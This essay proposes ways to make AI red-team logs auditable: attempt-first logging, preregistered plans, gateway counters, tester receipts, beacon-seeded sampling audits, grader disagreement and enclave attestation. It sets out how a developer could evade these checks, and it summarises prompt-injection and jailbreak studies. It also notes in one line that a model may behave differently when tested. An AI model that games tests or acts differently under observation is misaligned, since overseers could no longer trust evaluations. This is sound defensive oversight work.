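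Adding up the totals isn't enough, because Example Labs could enter a second "refused" for four other attempts and bring the sum to 250. The draft therefore forbids two outcomes for one attempt, and the auditor has to compare numbers one by one. An outcome without an attempt is also suspicious, since it may be an invented refusal. Such figures easily go wrong. A sample report from January in Kamimura's *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs* (2026) gives 145,000 attempts and 145,000 outcomes, but a total of 150,000 events instead of 290,000.

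An opening without a closing may mean that work is still in progress, so the rule needs a deadline. VeritasChain's article *100 Charges, Zero AI Logs* describes version 1.1 of CAP-SRP, from March 2026, which sets a 72-hour limit for requests awaiting human review. Grading a long red-team conversation could take longer, so Example Labs might allow 14 days and count any attempt still open after that as a successful attack, which would remove the incentive to delay grading.

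Two of the draft's rules don't suit red-teaming. The draft calls for a hash of the prompt but doesn't require a nonce, so attackers could guess prompts and check them against a public log. It also forbids keeping the original prompt, but auditors of a red-team log need the sealed record to check the grade.

### What the refusal draft claims

The draft is an individual submission, so the IETF has not endorsed it. The current version, numbered 04 but the fifth in the series, is dated 24 October 2026 and expires in April 2027 unless Kamimura renews it. Kamimura knows of no implementation outside VeritasChain, whose proof of concept has not yet been assessed against the draft. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted a package of these records as evidence.

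The draft's claims have narrowed over the year. The January version already said that it does not offer "cryptographic proof that no unlogged generation occurred", and the current version keeps that sentence. But in August, Kamimura still wrote in version 03 that logging the attempt first "prevents selective logging". Version 04 replaces this with the narrower claim that a verifier can see when a registered attempt has no outcome. VeritasChain is less careful in its own publicity. In its February article *Why We Need Cryptographic Proof of What AI Refused to Generate*, it promises a receipt for every attempt and "No gaps."

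Version 04 also acknowledges that if somebody removes an attempt together with its outcome, the totals still balance. Suppose the four missing outcomes are found, so that all 250 attempts have closings. If Example Labs then deleted the five successes and their openings, the log would show 245 attempts and 245 outcomes. An append-only log makes this impossible once it contains the openings, so the protection depends on how soon they are registered. The draft's most basic arrangement keeps events on the developer's own computers and registers them once a day. A developer could delete unwanted attempts before each day's registration, and the totals would still balance. The strictest arrangement allows a delay of only seconds. For red-teaming, the firm should send the opening to the log, wait for a receipt, and only then send the first prompt.

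### Registering the campaign in advance

The worked entry for EX-0412 refers to Plan 17. Example Labs would log a commitment to this plan before the first attempt, along with a public summary of its size and dates. The plan specifies the system (M-07), the outside firm, the harm category, the grading rule, what to do after a crash, and a stopping rule, such as "stop after 250 attempts or at 6 p.m. on Friday, whatever the results".

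A short calculation shows the value of such a plan. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how much a test with no failures should change a reader's mind. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers in either 1% or 0.5% of attempts. If the attempts are roughly independent, the chance of 458 clean attempts in a row is $0.99^{458}$, or about 1%, at the higher rate and $0.995^{458}$, or about 10%, at the lower rate. A clean result therefore favours the lower rate by about ten to one.

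That assumes the developer ran the test once. Suppose it could run up to 100 such campaigns in secret and publish the first clean one. It would get a clean result about 63% of the time with the more dangerous model and almost always with the safer one, so the odds would shrink from ten to one to about 1.6 to one. The campaigns would take at most 45,800 attempts in total, less than a quarter of the 198,000 in Anthropic's January result. If Example Labs had to register every campaign in advance, readers would see the failed ones next to the clean one.

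Kaur suggests fixing the harm categories, the rate the test should be able to detect, the sampling and the decision criteria before testing starts. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists three habits this would restrain: stopping when the results look good, changing the measured outcome afterwards, and reporting selectively. All three inflated false positives in research on people before they appeared in AI research.

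*The Fly That Stopped* (2026) gives a working example from security testing by AI agents. Every campaign after an exploratory first run fixed its hypotheses, decision rules and analysis code by hash beforehand. The plans also set conditions for halting. When a piece of software updated itself during one campaign, the resulting failures triggered a halt. The reviewer countersigned the removal of the affected results, and the campaign resumed with automatic updates switched off. Removing those results was probably right, but a rule for discarding results can also be used to hide bad ones, so a red-team log should keep discarded attempts and mark them. The reviewer also wasn't independent, because the same author directed both builder and reviewer, which were separate AI-assisted coding sessions.

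Registration is still voluntary in AI. *Reproducibility* (2025) reported that research venues did not require it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, gives full credit only if the developer states whether it registered its interpretation of possible results beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a similar question about whether a verifiable, timestamped plan came before the evaluation.

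A registered plan would reveal whether a developer left a campaign unreported, stopped it early or extended it until the numbers improved, but not whether the developer ran private tests first and registered only the campaigns it expected to go well.

### Counting at the gateway

The outside firm could also forget to open an entry, or agree with Example Labs not to. Counting test sessions separately would reveal the missing entry. Example Labs would set up a separate copy of M-07 for testing, reachable only through a single gateway. The gateway would number each new session in sequence and sign a total at the end of the day. If it counted 263 sessions and the log contained 250 attempts, someone would have to explain the other 13.

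Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, recommends sequence numbers because, without them, an auditor can't tell a period when nothing happened from one whose records someone deleted.

The counter is useful only if Example Labs can't reset it, so a contractor or the outside firm should hold the gateway's signing key. The gateway should also close each session at the limit set in the plan, such as 30 messages. Otherwise a tester could make twenty attempts in one long session and log only the last. The counter would be much less useful on the public service, where it would count a few hundred attacks along with millions of ordinary conversations.

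### Receipts for testers

Outside testers know which attempts they made. They can prove this to others if the gateway gives them a signed receipt for each session, with the session number, the time and the manifest. If no matching entry appears in the log by the deadline, the testers publish the receipt. The receipt doesn't contain the prompt, so it is safe to publish, and a dishonest tester can't forge one without the gateway's key.

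The January version of the refusal draft has something similar, a "refusal receipt" for users whose requests the system has turned down. That would not work for red-teaming, because a tester whose request the system answered would have no receipt. The gateway has to issue the receipt at the start of the session, before anyone knows the outcome.

Receipts are a strong check on whether the developer has left out attempts by outsiders, but a weak one for attempts by its own staff. Example Labs knows which attempts came from its employees, so if it wanted to drop some, it would drop those. If it instead dropped six at random, and outside testers held receipts for half of all attempts, the chance that at least one of the six had a receipt would be $1 - 0.5^6$, or 98%. Confidentiality agreements could also prevent outside testers from publishing receipts, so the testing firm's contract should explicitly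 allow it.

### Checkpoints at fixed intervals

Example Labs could send checkpoints at fixed intervals, even when nothing has happened. If it sent them only after activity, outsiders couldn't tell whether a gap meant that nothing had happened or that the lab had hidden something. One forum proposal, meant for the internal logs of AI agents, would have a company publish a short commitment to its log every 50 milliseconds. That makes 1.7 million commitments a day, or about 55 megabytes at 32 bytes each. Because the interval never changes, competitors can't use the timing to work out how many agents are running. After an incident, the company could reveal the relevant part of the log and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had only added to the log since.

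A red-team log could use far fewer commitments. The interval between them only has to be shorter than an attempt, so that the opening is on record before anyone sees the result. EX-0412 ran from 10:02 to 10:47, so a commitment every minute would have put its opening on record long before the attempt produced a result. Automated attacks with a single prompt would need an interval of perhaps a second.

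Frequent commitments also let the firm record openings at once while following the advice to publish entries only once a day. The firm can put the openings in a private log, send the witnesses a commitment to that log's checkpoint every minute, and publish the entries in the evening. Auditors can later open the commitments and check that nothing disappeared during the day. Fixed intervals prevent Example Labs from adding or removing entries afterwards, but the commitments can't reveal an attempt that never enters the private log.

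### Private copies and "research"

A determined developer can get around these measures in two simple ways. It can copy M-07's weights to another server and attack the copy, or it can attack the official test system and call the work research, which the developer doesn't log.

| Measure | Attacks on a private copy | Attacks described as research |
|---|---|---|
| Logging the attempt first | Missed | Missed |
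| Registered plan | Missed | Missed, because nobody registers one |
| Gateway counter | Missed | Detected if they go through the gateway |
| Tester receipts | Detected only if an outside tester took part and got a receipt | Detected only if an outside tester took part |
| Fixed-interval checkpoints | Missed | Missed |

The research excuse is much easier to deal with than private copies. The log's rules can count every session through the gateway as an attempt, regardless of its stated purpose. Private copies have the same hashes as the originals, and a developer has good reasons to make them, since it attacks its models throughout development to improve them. A developer can use secure hardware to prove that a particular copy logged its sessions, but other copies may exist. Kamimura also cautions that attestation alone doesn't establish that every request was logged.

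Example Labs can make its private attacks matter less without disclosing them. It first publishes the manifest for M-07. The outside firm then chooses 250 attacks that the lab hasn't seen, runs them once and logs every result. Example Labs may have tried 27 variants in private, but it couldn't have picked the one that happened to do best on these attacks, because it made its choice before the firm chose them. The published success rate is therefore a fair estimate for attacks of that kind.

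If the lab's own staff found a serious jailbreak in August and kept it quiet, the log won't include it unless the outside firm finds it too. Example Labs could sign a statement that it knows of no other successful attack on M-07. An employee who knew about the jailbreak could then show that the company had lied, which is a more serious accusation than withholding a result.

### What happened with clinical trials

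Medicine had the same problem. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared 74 trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the published literature. The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of these. Of the other 36, journals published only three as negative, published 11 in a form that suggested a positive result, and did not publish 22. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all 74 positive. Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials because companies had to register with the FDA any trial they meant to use in an application.

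Public registration of clinical trials grew quickly once leading medical journals began, in 2005, to refuse trials that had not been registered. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, reported that the number of trials on the main US registry rose from 13,153 to 22,714 in those months.

Compliance with the separate duty to publish results has been much worse. A 2007 US law requires many trials to report results to the registry within a year of completion. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The researchers suggested that weak enforcement was the likely reason.

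These figures suggest that a compulsory red-team log would need penalties for missing outcomes as well as for missing plans. Unreported red-team attacks would also be harder to detect than unreported drug trials. A drug trial needs patients, doctors, hospitals and usually an ethics committee, so many outsiders know that it took place, but one employee with a server can attack a private copy. DeVito and colleagues could calculate that 36% of the results were missing because they knew from the registry how many to expect, and there is no such total for a developer's private attacks.

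A developer can therefore show that its log is complete only for a defined scope, and only if someone outside the company counts attempts at the point of access. Example Labs could support the claim that the outside firm opened 250 sessions with M-07 through the test gateway between 14 and 18 September, and that each session has exactly one outcome in the log. The contractor's counter and the firm's receipts would both have to show 250 sessions. Nobody outside Example Labs could check a claim that it had logged all its red-teaming, because they would have no independent count to compare with the log.

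## Checking a sample of sealed entries and reading the totals

Even if the contractor's counter, the firm's receipts and the log all show 250 sessions, Example Labs could have recorded "refused" for a conversation in which Example-3 revealed the bread recipe, and the public would see only a hash. An auditor therefore has to open the sealed records and grade them again. At ten minutes a record, one person could check all 250 in about 42 hours, but an automated campaign of 100,000 attempts would take about eight years, so for large logs the auditor opens a random sample.

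### Sealing first, drawing afterwards

An audit by sampling could go like this.

1. The campaign ends. Every entry is in the log with its commitments, and the witnesses have countersigned a checkpoint that covers them all.
2. At a time that the test plan fixed in advance, say noon on 1 October, a public source produces a random number, the seed.
3. Anyone can turn the seed into a list of entries. Hash the seed together with the number 1, divide the result by the number of entries, and use the remainder to pick the first entry. Do the same with 2, 3 and so on.
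4. Example Labs gives the auditor the sealed record and nonce for each entry on the list, under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor checks the hashes.
5. The auditor grades each record under the rule named in the plan, without knowing the recorded grade. Example Labs then opens the outcome field, which has its own commitment, and the auditor compares the two grades.
6. The auditor publishes how many records it opened, how many failed the hash check and how many grades differed. A record that Example Labs can't or won't open counts as a false grade.

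If Example Labs knew which entries would be checked before it sealed them, it could grade those honestly and falsify the rest. It could also cheat if it chose the seed that determines the sample. When 1% of grades are false, about one in twenty random samples of 299 entries contains none of them, so the lab could try twenty or so seeds on a laptop and announce one whose sample misses every false grade. Using the log's root hash as the seed has the same problem, because the lab can repeatedly change one nonce, recompute the root and look at the new sample before the witnesses sign.

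A public random beacon, a service that publishes a fresh random number at fixed times, prevents this. In drand, a beacon run by a group of companies and universities, each member holds part of a signing key, and a set number of them must cooperate to produce each value. A smaller group can neither predict the value nor change it. The plan has to specify in advance which value it will use, or Example Labs could wait for a favorable one.

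Colorado audits its elections in the same order. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2023), counties that can export their machines' record of each ballot must hash the exported file and upload it by the tenth day after the election. On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die at an open meeting until they have a seed of at least 20 digits. By midnight, the state publishes the list of paper ballots each county must pull. WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reports that Georgia also uses dice, and that randomly picked state employees rolled 20 of them in November to start audits in 20 counties. Dice work well for an occasional audit, but a beacon is more practical for a log audited every month.

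### How many records to open

If a share $f$ of the grades is false and the auditor opens $n$ records at random, the chance of finding at least one false grade is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

because each record has a chance of $1 - f$ of being fine, and all $n$ have to be fine for the auditor to find nothing. With $f$ at 1%, 299 openings give a 95% chance. With $f$ at 0.1%, it takes 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the number is three divided by $f$. At ten minutes each, the auditor would need about 50 hours for 299 records and 500 hours for 2,995.

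The size of the log hardly affects these numbers, so sampling takes little work even when the log is large. A sample of 299 works about as well on a million entries as on 100,000. But if a sample of 299 from a log of 100,000 contains no false grades, the full log could still contain nearly 1,000.

That is a serious weakness if the developer needs to hide only a few results. Suppose five attempts out of 100,000 extracted something dangerous, and Example Labs recorded all five as refusals. Only 0.005% of the entries would be false, and opening 300 at random would reveal at least one of the five only about 1.5% of the time.

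### Looking hardest where the harm is greatest

When the false grades are few, it helps to think about the share of records the auditor opens. If the auditor opens a share $s$ of a group that contains $k$ false grades, each one escapes with a chance of $1 - s$, so the chance of catching at least one is about

$$1 - (1 - s)^k$$

For $k = 5$, a 95% chance requires checking $s = 45\%$ of the entries, which is 45,000 entries in the whole log. If all five attempts belong to the most serious harm category, and that category has 2,000 entries, 45% is only 900 entries.

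| Records opened | Drawn from | Chance of finding at least one of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | All 100,000 entries | 1.5% |
| 45,000 | All 100,000 entries | 95% |
| 300 | The 2,000 gravest | 56% |
| 900 | The 2,000 gravest | 95% |

The same reasoning shows how to divide a limited budget. If a hidden success does damage $w$ and the auditor opens a fraction $s$ of the records in its category, the damage that escapes the audit is on average $w(1 - s)$. The auditor should first reduce this where it is largest. If a hidden success in the gravest category would do five times as much damage as one elsewhere, the auditor would have to open 80% of the grave records before the average damage escaping the audit there fell to the level in the unopened rest of the log, since 5 × 0.2 = 1.

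The auditor should still reserve about 300 openings for the rest of the log, in case Example Labs files a serious attempt under a milder category. Such misfiling is harder if the registered plan fixes the category before anyone knows the result. The auditor should also check attempts recorded as errors, and those in the most serious category may be few enough to open them all.

To sample this way, the auditor must know which entries are severe, but the public log shows only a broad category. Example Labs can open the severity field of every entry to the auditor without revealing any prompts. The list of sampled entries should stay private until the outcomes are published, because the most severe category is sampled heavily and an attacker could use the list to work out which entries belong to it.

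Election officials have an easier problem. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) covers Texas's first "risk-limiting" audit, a method that 16 states already use. The Democrat won the Senate race by 12 percentage points. Each vote switched from one candidate to the other changes the gap by two votes, so the machines would have had to misread at least 6% of the ballots for the result to be wrong. By the first formula, comparing 49 random ballots with the machines' records would then turn up at least one such error 95% of the time. Real audits check more ballots to allow for harmless mistakes. A red-team log has no such margin, because a single hidden success can matter.

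Two features of Colorado's rule would still be worth copying. First, the state limits the chance that a wrong result survives the audit. This risk limit is at most 5% for statewide contests when auditors compare ballots with machine records. Second, if a sample doesn't meet the limit, officials draw more ballots, and they count all of them by hand if necessary. Example Labs could likewise agree in advance to open all 2,000 records if one grade in the most serious category turns out to be clearly falsified.

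A paper ballot also has an advantage over a sealed record because the voter marked it. Example Labs and the outside firm produce the record of a red-team attempt with their own software. The auditor can check that the grade fits the transcript, but not that Example-3 produced the transcript. The firm's own copy gives some protection against a fabricated transcript, as long as the firm is honest.

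### When graders disagree

Even honest graders will often grade the same answer differently. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked for fake news and wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla. A grader that looks for refusal phrases would count this as a successful attack, but a person might say it couldn't plausibly harm anyone.

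Wan and colleagues ran eight automated graders on the same 1,040 answers, which came from one type of attack on two older Llama models. By one researcher's labels, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3. The graders' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Their agreement with the researcher's labels ranged from 0.21 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

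Llama 3 appeared more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 2 with one grader, while another gave the reverse result. The first had flagged many refusals as harmful, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The other had missed most of the fake news and fake reviews. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. When a grader scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5s did.

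*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that graders differ in more than strictness, so a reader can't correct for the differences by assuming one grader is always stricter. For an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, one grader counted no successes in 150 attempts and another counted 56. For attacks in less common languages, the first grader counted 94 and the second only 4.

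*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) had one person label 618 answers without seeing the automated grade. Most were hard cases, including 341 on which the automated grader's five judgments had split. On those 341, the person and the grader agreed no more often than chance. On a sample of answers where the grader's judgments were unanimous, they agreed 79% of the time. Over the whole set, the person found 152 breaches that the grader had missed and rejected 60 that it had reported.

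An auditor therefore can't treat every difference as a lie. If honest graders differ on 3% of entries, a sample of 299 will contain about nine disagreements. Even if most of them favour the developer, that doesn't prove fraud. The program in that comparison also missed more breaches than it falsely reported, though nobody had a motive to cheat.

Rerunning the original grader helps distinguish an altered grade from a grader's mistake. EX-0412 names its grader as program G-4, so the auditor can run G-4 on the opened record a few times. If G-4 keeps returning "success" where the log has "refused", somebody probably changed the grade. If it returns "refused" again even though the record contains a working recipe, G-4 is a poor grader and Example Labs may not have changed the grade.

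Colorado's rule has a sensible procedure for when audit board members disagree. At least two members from different parties retrieve each ballot or watch staff retrieve it, and the board interprets the marks using a written guide. If the members can't all agree on what the voter meant, they record the disagreement. Red-team auditors could do the same and publish the number of unresolved cases, instead of forcing each one into "refused" or "success".

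Random sampling also lets the auditor correct the published total. Suppose a log reports a success rate of 4.9%, and the auditor opens 300 random entries recorded as refused or blocked and finds that six were at least partial successes. That is 2% of the sample, so the true success rate is probably nearer 6.8%. With only six cases, anything from about 5.6% to 9% is plausible.

Disagreement between graders can also reduce how much an auditor has to read. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, all eight graders rejected 918 of the 1,040 answers, accepted 10, and split on the other 112. Those 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes the human had found. One grader missed only three successes in total, so the 918 rejected answers contained at most three, and someone who read only the other 122 would have found at least 45. An auditor could run several graders over all 100,000 sealed records and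 read the ones they split on or accept. This would be much better than blind sampling at finding five hidden successes, but it exposes every record to the auditor's software, and the graders may all miss the same successes.

### What a clean total shows

Suppose the audit goes well, every grade is correct, and the log shows 3,000 attempts with no successes. If the true success rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. A reader can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 0.1%, provided that the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers would do. At a rate of 0.1%, a million real attempts would produce about 1,000 successes.

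Most published results don't support even this calculation. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by AI developers and found only one measure of harm with exact counts of both failures and trials. An audited log would supply both counts.

Independence is the harder condition to meet because testers reuse templates, and if one version of a prompt fails, similar versions will probably fail too. The usual correction divides the number of attempts by $1 + (m - 1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of attempts in each family of similar prompts and $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a family are. If the 3,000 attempts fall into families of 25 and $\rho$ is 0.1, they count as about 880 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.34%. Kaur uses this correction as an approximation.

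For a skilled human tester, the loss is greater. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. Anthropic's 198,000 attempts, over some 1,700 hours, produced no universal jailbreak. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound would be 0.0015% per attempt. If they were 170 campaigns of ten hours each, the bound would be about 1.8% per campaign. We can't tell from the published figures which is closer to the truth. This is a good reason for a log to link attempts to campaigns, as EX-0412 does.

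Kaur sees value in tests for harms that occur around 1% of the time, where a few hundred clean attempts are strong evidence, stronger than a single failure would be in the other direction. The same number of clean attempts is almost worthless for rare harms. If a model gives a catastrophic answer either once in 100,000 attempts or once in 200,000, even 100,000 clean, independent attempts would shift the odds towards the safer rate by a factor of only about 1.6. For harms that may be this rare, Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

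Better attackers can reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a team's campaigns break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. A single failed campaign then shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine, while a standard set of prompts might need thousands of clean answers to achieve the same shift. But the reader needs to know both percentages, because a team that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones provides far less information when it fails. To measure the 90%, the team has to attack a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Example Labs could have the outside firm attack a copy of Example-3 with its safeguards removed and log those attempts under a separate manifest.

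### How instructions and attackers change the rate

The instructions that testers receive also affect what they find. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took five real sets of instructions from organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AISI, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An AI attacker used each version to attack five models, making 22,500 attacks in all.

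Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. Instructions that defined the harm had a lower success rate (15.1%) than those that didn't (18.7%). Medium-length instructions succeeded less often than short or long ones. On GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, attacks aimed at "physical harm" in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, but the rate fell to 5.3% when the instructions named ricin manufacture specifically.

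The results for examples and definitions are the least certain, because each set of instructions used examples throughout or not at all, and likewise definitions, so some other feature of the set may explain the results. The attackers were also programs, and human testers may react differently. Still, a developer that wanted a low success rate could probably get one by defining the harm carefully and leaving out examples, without falsifying any grades. Feffer and colleagues want organisations to publish their instructions, or at least describe them if the text is dangerous. In a red-team log, the test plan could include the description and a commitment to the full text.

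The strength of the attacker can matter far more. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models, mainly with prompt injections, which are instructions planted in the web pages, emails or files that an AI agent reads. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the model successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Two honest logs of the same model on the same scenarios could therefore show attack success rates that differ by a factor of six.

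In the accompanying paper, *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. They also found that, with the same number of queries, an attacker that saw each answer before writing the next prompt succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts, and that its advantage grew with the number of queries.

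OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the newer model's failure rate varies widely with the test. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, where the attacker writes to the model as a user. When GPT-Red repeated on GPT-5.6 the exercise it had run on GPT-5.1, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. But on attacks and settings that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of training and chosen to be hard, GPT-5.6 still failed between 11% and almost 50% of the time. A report could use any of these as its headline figure. When failures are very rare, grading errors can also decide the result. When the researchers replayed the old human attacks on GPT-5.6, the grader reported one success, and a person who read it found that the grader was wrong.

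Data from a public hacking platform suggest the same effect on a larger scale. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users and found that automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Some of that gap may reflect skill, since the 5.2% of users who automated their attacks were probably not typical.

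A model may also behave differently when someone is testing it, so even an accurate record of the test may be a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use.

### Recorded is not the same as trustworthy

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of cryptography and AI, raises a more basic objection. It lists as a misconception the belief that recording a model's training data and answers on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy. A record that model X received a question and gave a certain answer doesn't prove that X produced the answer. Even with such a proof, a reader would know which model ran but not whether it behaves as users expect. In discussing labels for AI-generated content, Allen and colleagues write that a blockchain offers "integrity of claims, not verification of their truth", so a wrong label, once recorded, stays on the blockchain forever.

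All of this applies to a red-team log too, but preserving a false claim is useful if somebody can later punish the developer for it. Without a log, a developer accused of exaggerating can say that it meant a different test or version. A log entry of "refused" is a signed and dated statement about one attempt on one manifest, which an auditor or a former employee can compare with the sealed record.

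How well this deters lying depends on how likely the audit is to catch it. Suppose Example Labs gains by hiding the five successes, but loses that gain and pays a penalty if caught. Opening 300 entries from the whole log gives a 1.5% chance of catching the company, so the penalty has to be about 66 times the gain before lying becomes a loss on average. Opening 900 entries from the gravest category gives a 95% chance, so a penalty of about a nineteenth of the gain is enough. Few regulators or customers could impose the larger penalty on a company of Anthropic's or OpenAI's size.

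A developer could hire weak attackers, give them poor instructions and truthfully log 3,000 failures, and no penalty for false statements would apply. Readers can guard against this only if the log also shows who the attackers were, what instructions they had, and how often the same people succeeded against a model known to be unsafe.

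## Running the tests inside secure hardware enclaves

An auditor who opens EX-0412 still can't tell whether Example-3 wrote the transcript, because the outside firm and Example Labs could have agreed to replace the bread recipe with a polite refusal before sealing the record.

Running the test inside an enclave makes such a swap much harder. An enclave, which engineers usually call a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a computer where even the computer's owner can't read or change what happens. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of which software the enclave is running. Together, the isolation and the attestation let a log entry show that a particular system, under particular hidden prompts, produced a particular score.

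### From a key in the chip to a signed report

An enclave's security starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. As Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals*, the chip derives a private key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's server enclaves, explains that AMD's root key signs one key for each processor family, the family key signs a certificate for each chip's key, and the chip's key signs the reports. The chip also creates a temporary key whenever an enclave starts and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.

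Suppose the outside firm wants to run 250 secret prompts against Example-3 on a rented server.

1. The enclave starts. Each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the test program. These hashes are the *measurement*.
2. The test program generates a fresh pair of keys. The chip signs the measurement together with the new public key, and the result is the *attestation report*.
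3. The firm and Example Labs each check the report. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks. The signature must lead back to the manufacturer, the measurement must match the expected one, and the report must contain a random number that the checker has only just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
4. Only now do they send in their secrets, encrypted with the enclave's public key. The firm sends its prompts and Example Labs its weights.
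5. The program runs the prompts and grades the answers. The chip signs the result, and the enclave shuts down.

To know which measurement to expect, the firm needs *reproducible builds*. The test program's developers publish its source code and build instructions, and anyone who follows them gets the same file, bit for bit, and so the same hash. The firm can build the program itself or rely on someone it trusts to do so. Anyone who gets a different hash can expose a substituted program by publishing that hash. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that without public source code, an outsider learns only that a program with this hash is running, not whether it has a back door.

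Only the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers, the chip's firmware and microcode. Trask and colleagues accept this because everyone has to trust the manufacturer's signature anyway, and because these layers are the same for every customer, so a host can't prepare a special version for one victim.

The measurement covers the software as it was at the start. If the enclave ran a remote-login service, an administrator could change the test program after the chip had signed its hash. Trask and colleagues therefore want an operating system without logins, keyboard or screen, and applications that can't send data out except as agreed. A hash taken at the start doesn't change when the software does, so their login example casts doubt on their speculation that a model tampering with its own test harness would cause a hash mismatch and halt the machine. Detecting later changes requires an additional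 mechanism, such as the running list of file hashes that Imamura describes for Linux.

### A signed score for hidden prompts

The weights and prompts arrive after the enclave has started, so the measurement doesn't include them. The test program has to hash them itself and pass the hashes to the chip. An attestation report has room for only a short string of extra data, so the program writes a list $d$ and puts its hash in the report:

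$$A = \text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(m,\ H(d)\big), \qquad d = (h_{\text{system}},\ h_{\text{prompts}},\ h_{\text{grader}},\ R,\ t)$$

$m$ is the measurement of the test program, the three $h$ values are hashes of the system, the prompts and the grading program, $R$ is the score, and $t$ is a value that shows when the test ran. Example Labs publishes $A$ and $d$ in the log. If $h_{\text{system}}$ matches the manifest M-07 and $h_{\text{prompts}}$ matches a commitment in the registered plan, a reader can conclude without seeing the prompts that M-07 got, say, 12 successes in 250 attempts. The hash of the prompts needs a nonce, like any other commitment in the log.

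The test program could set $t$ to the root of the log's latest checkpoint, since someone who reads the log months later can't have sent the enclave a random number when the test ran. The report must then have been produced after that checkpoint and before the first checkpoint that includes it.

The program can also have the chip sign a commitment to each transcript. An auditor who opens EX-0412 would then know that Example-3 generated the answers and that nobody edited them before they were logged.

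A signed grade can still be wrong. Bicakci, who designed a similar record for AI-assisted grant evaluation, stresses that attestation certifies only that the declared model processed the unaltered input, not that the decision was good. If grader G-4 overlooks the bread recipe and returns "refused", the chip will sign that incorrect grade.

Imamura notes that a developer may also run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones, each with a valid signature. The host can always switch off the enclave or block its messages. An attested test therefore still needs a log entry before it starts, so that readers can see if a result is missing.

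### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Cambridge, describes the whole procedure, including how a user could later check that the model answering is the one an auditor tested. The procedure has three parts, each in its own enclave.

The first is optional. Enclaves often have little memory, so the provider may want to test a smaller, quantized copy of its model. The provider checks the enclave's attestation and sends in the full model, encrypted. The enclave makes the smaller copy, hashes both versions, and signs a statement that the copy came from the full model. It returns the copy to the provider and posts the statement to a transparency log.

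The audit comes next.

1. A fresh enclave starts and publishes an attestation containing its public key.
2. The provider sends in the model and the auditor sends in the audit code and prompts, all encrypted. Neither sees the other's files.
3. The enclave runs the audit code and the model in a sandbox, a walled-off area from which they can't interfere with the hashes.
4. The audit code produces a single overall result. The enclave signs it together with the hashes of the model and the audit, posts it to the log and shuts down.

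A third enclave serves the model to users. It downloads the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its own. When the provider loads the model, the enclave hashes it and stops if the hash doesn't match the audited model's. The user checks the attestation and sends an encrypted prompt. The reply comes with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. A user who gets the bread recipe from a model with a clean audit can take that statement to a regulator.

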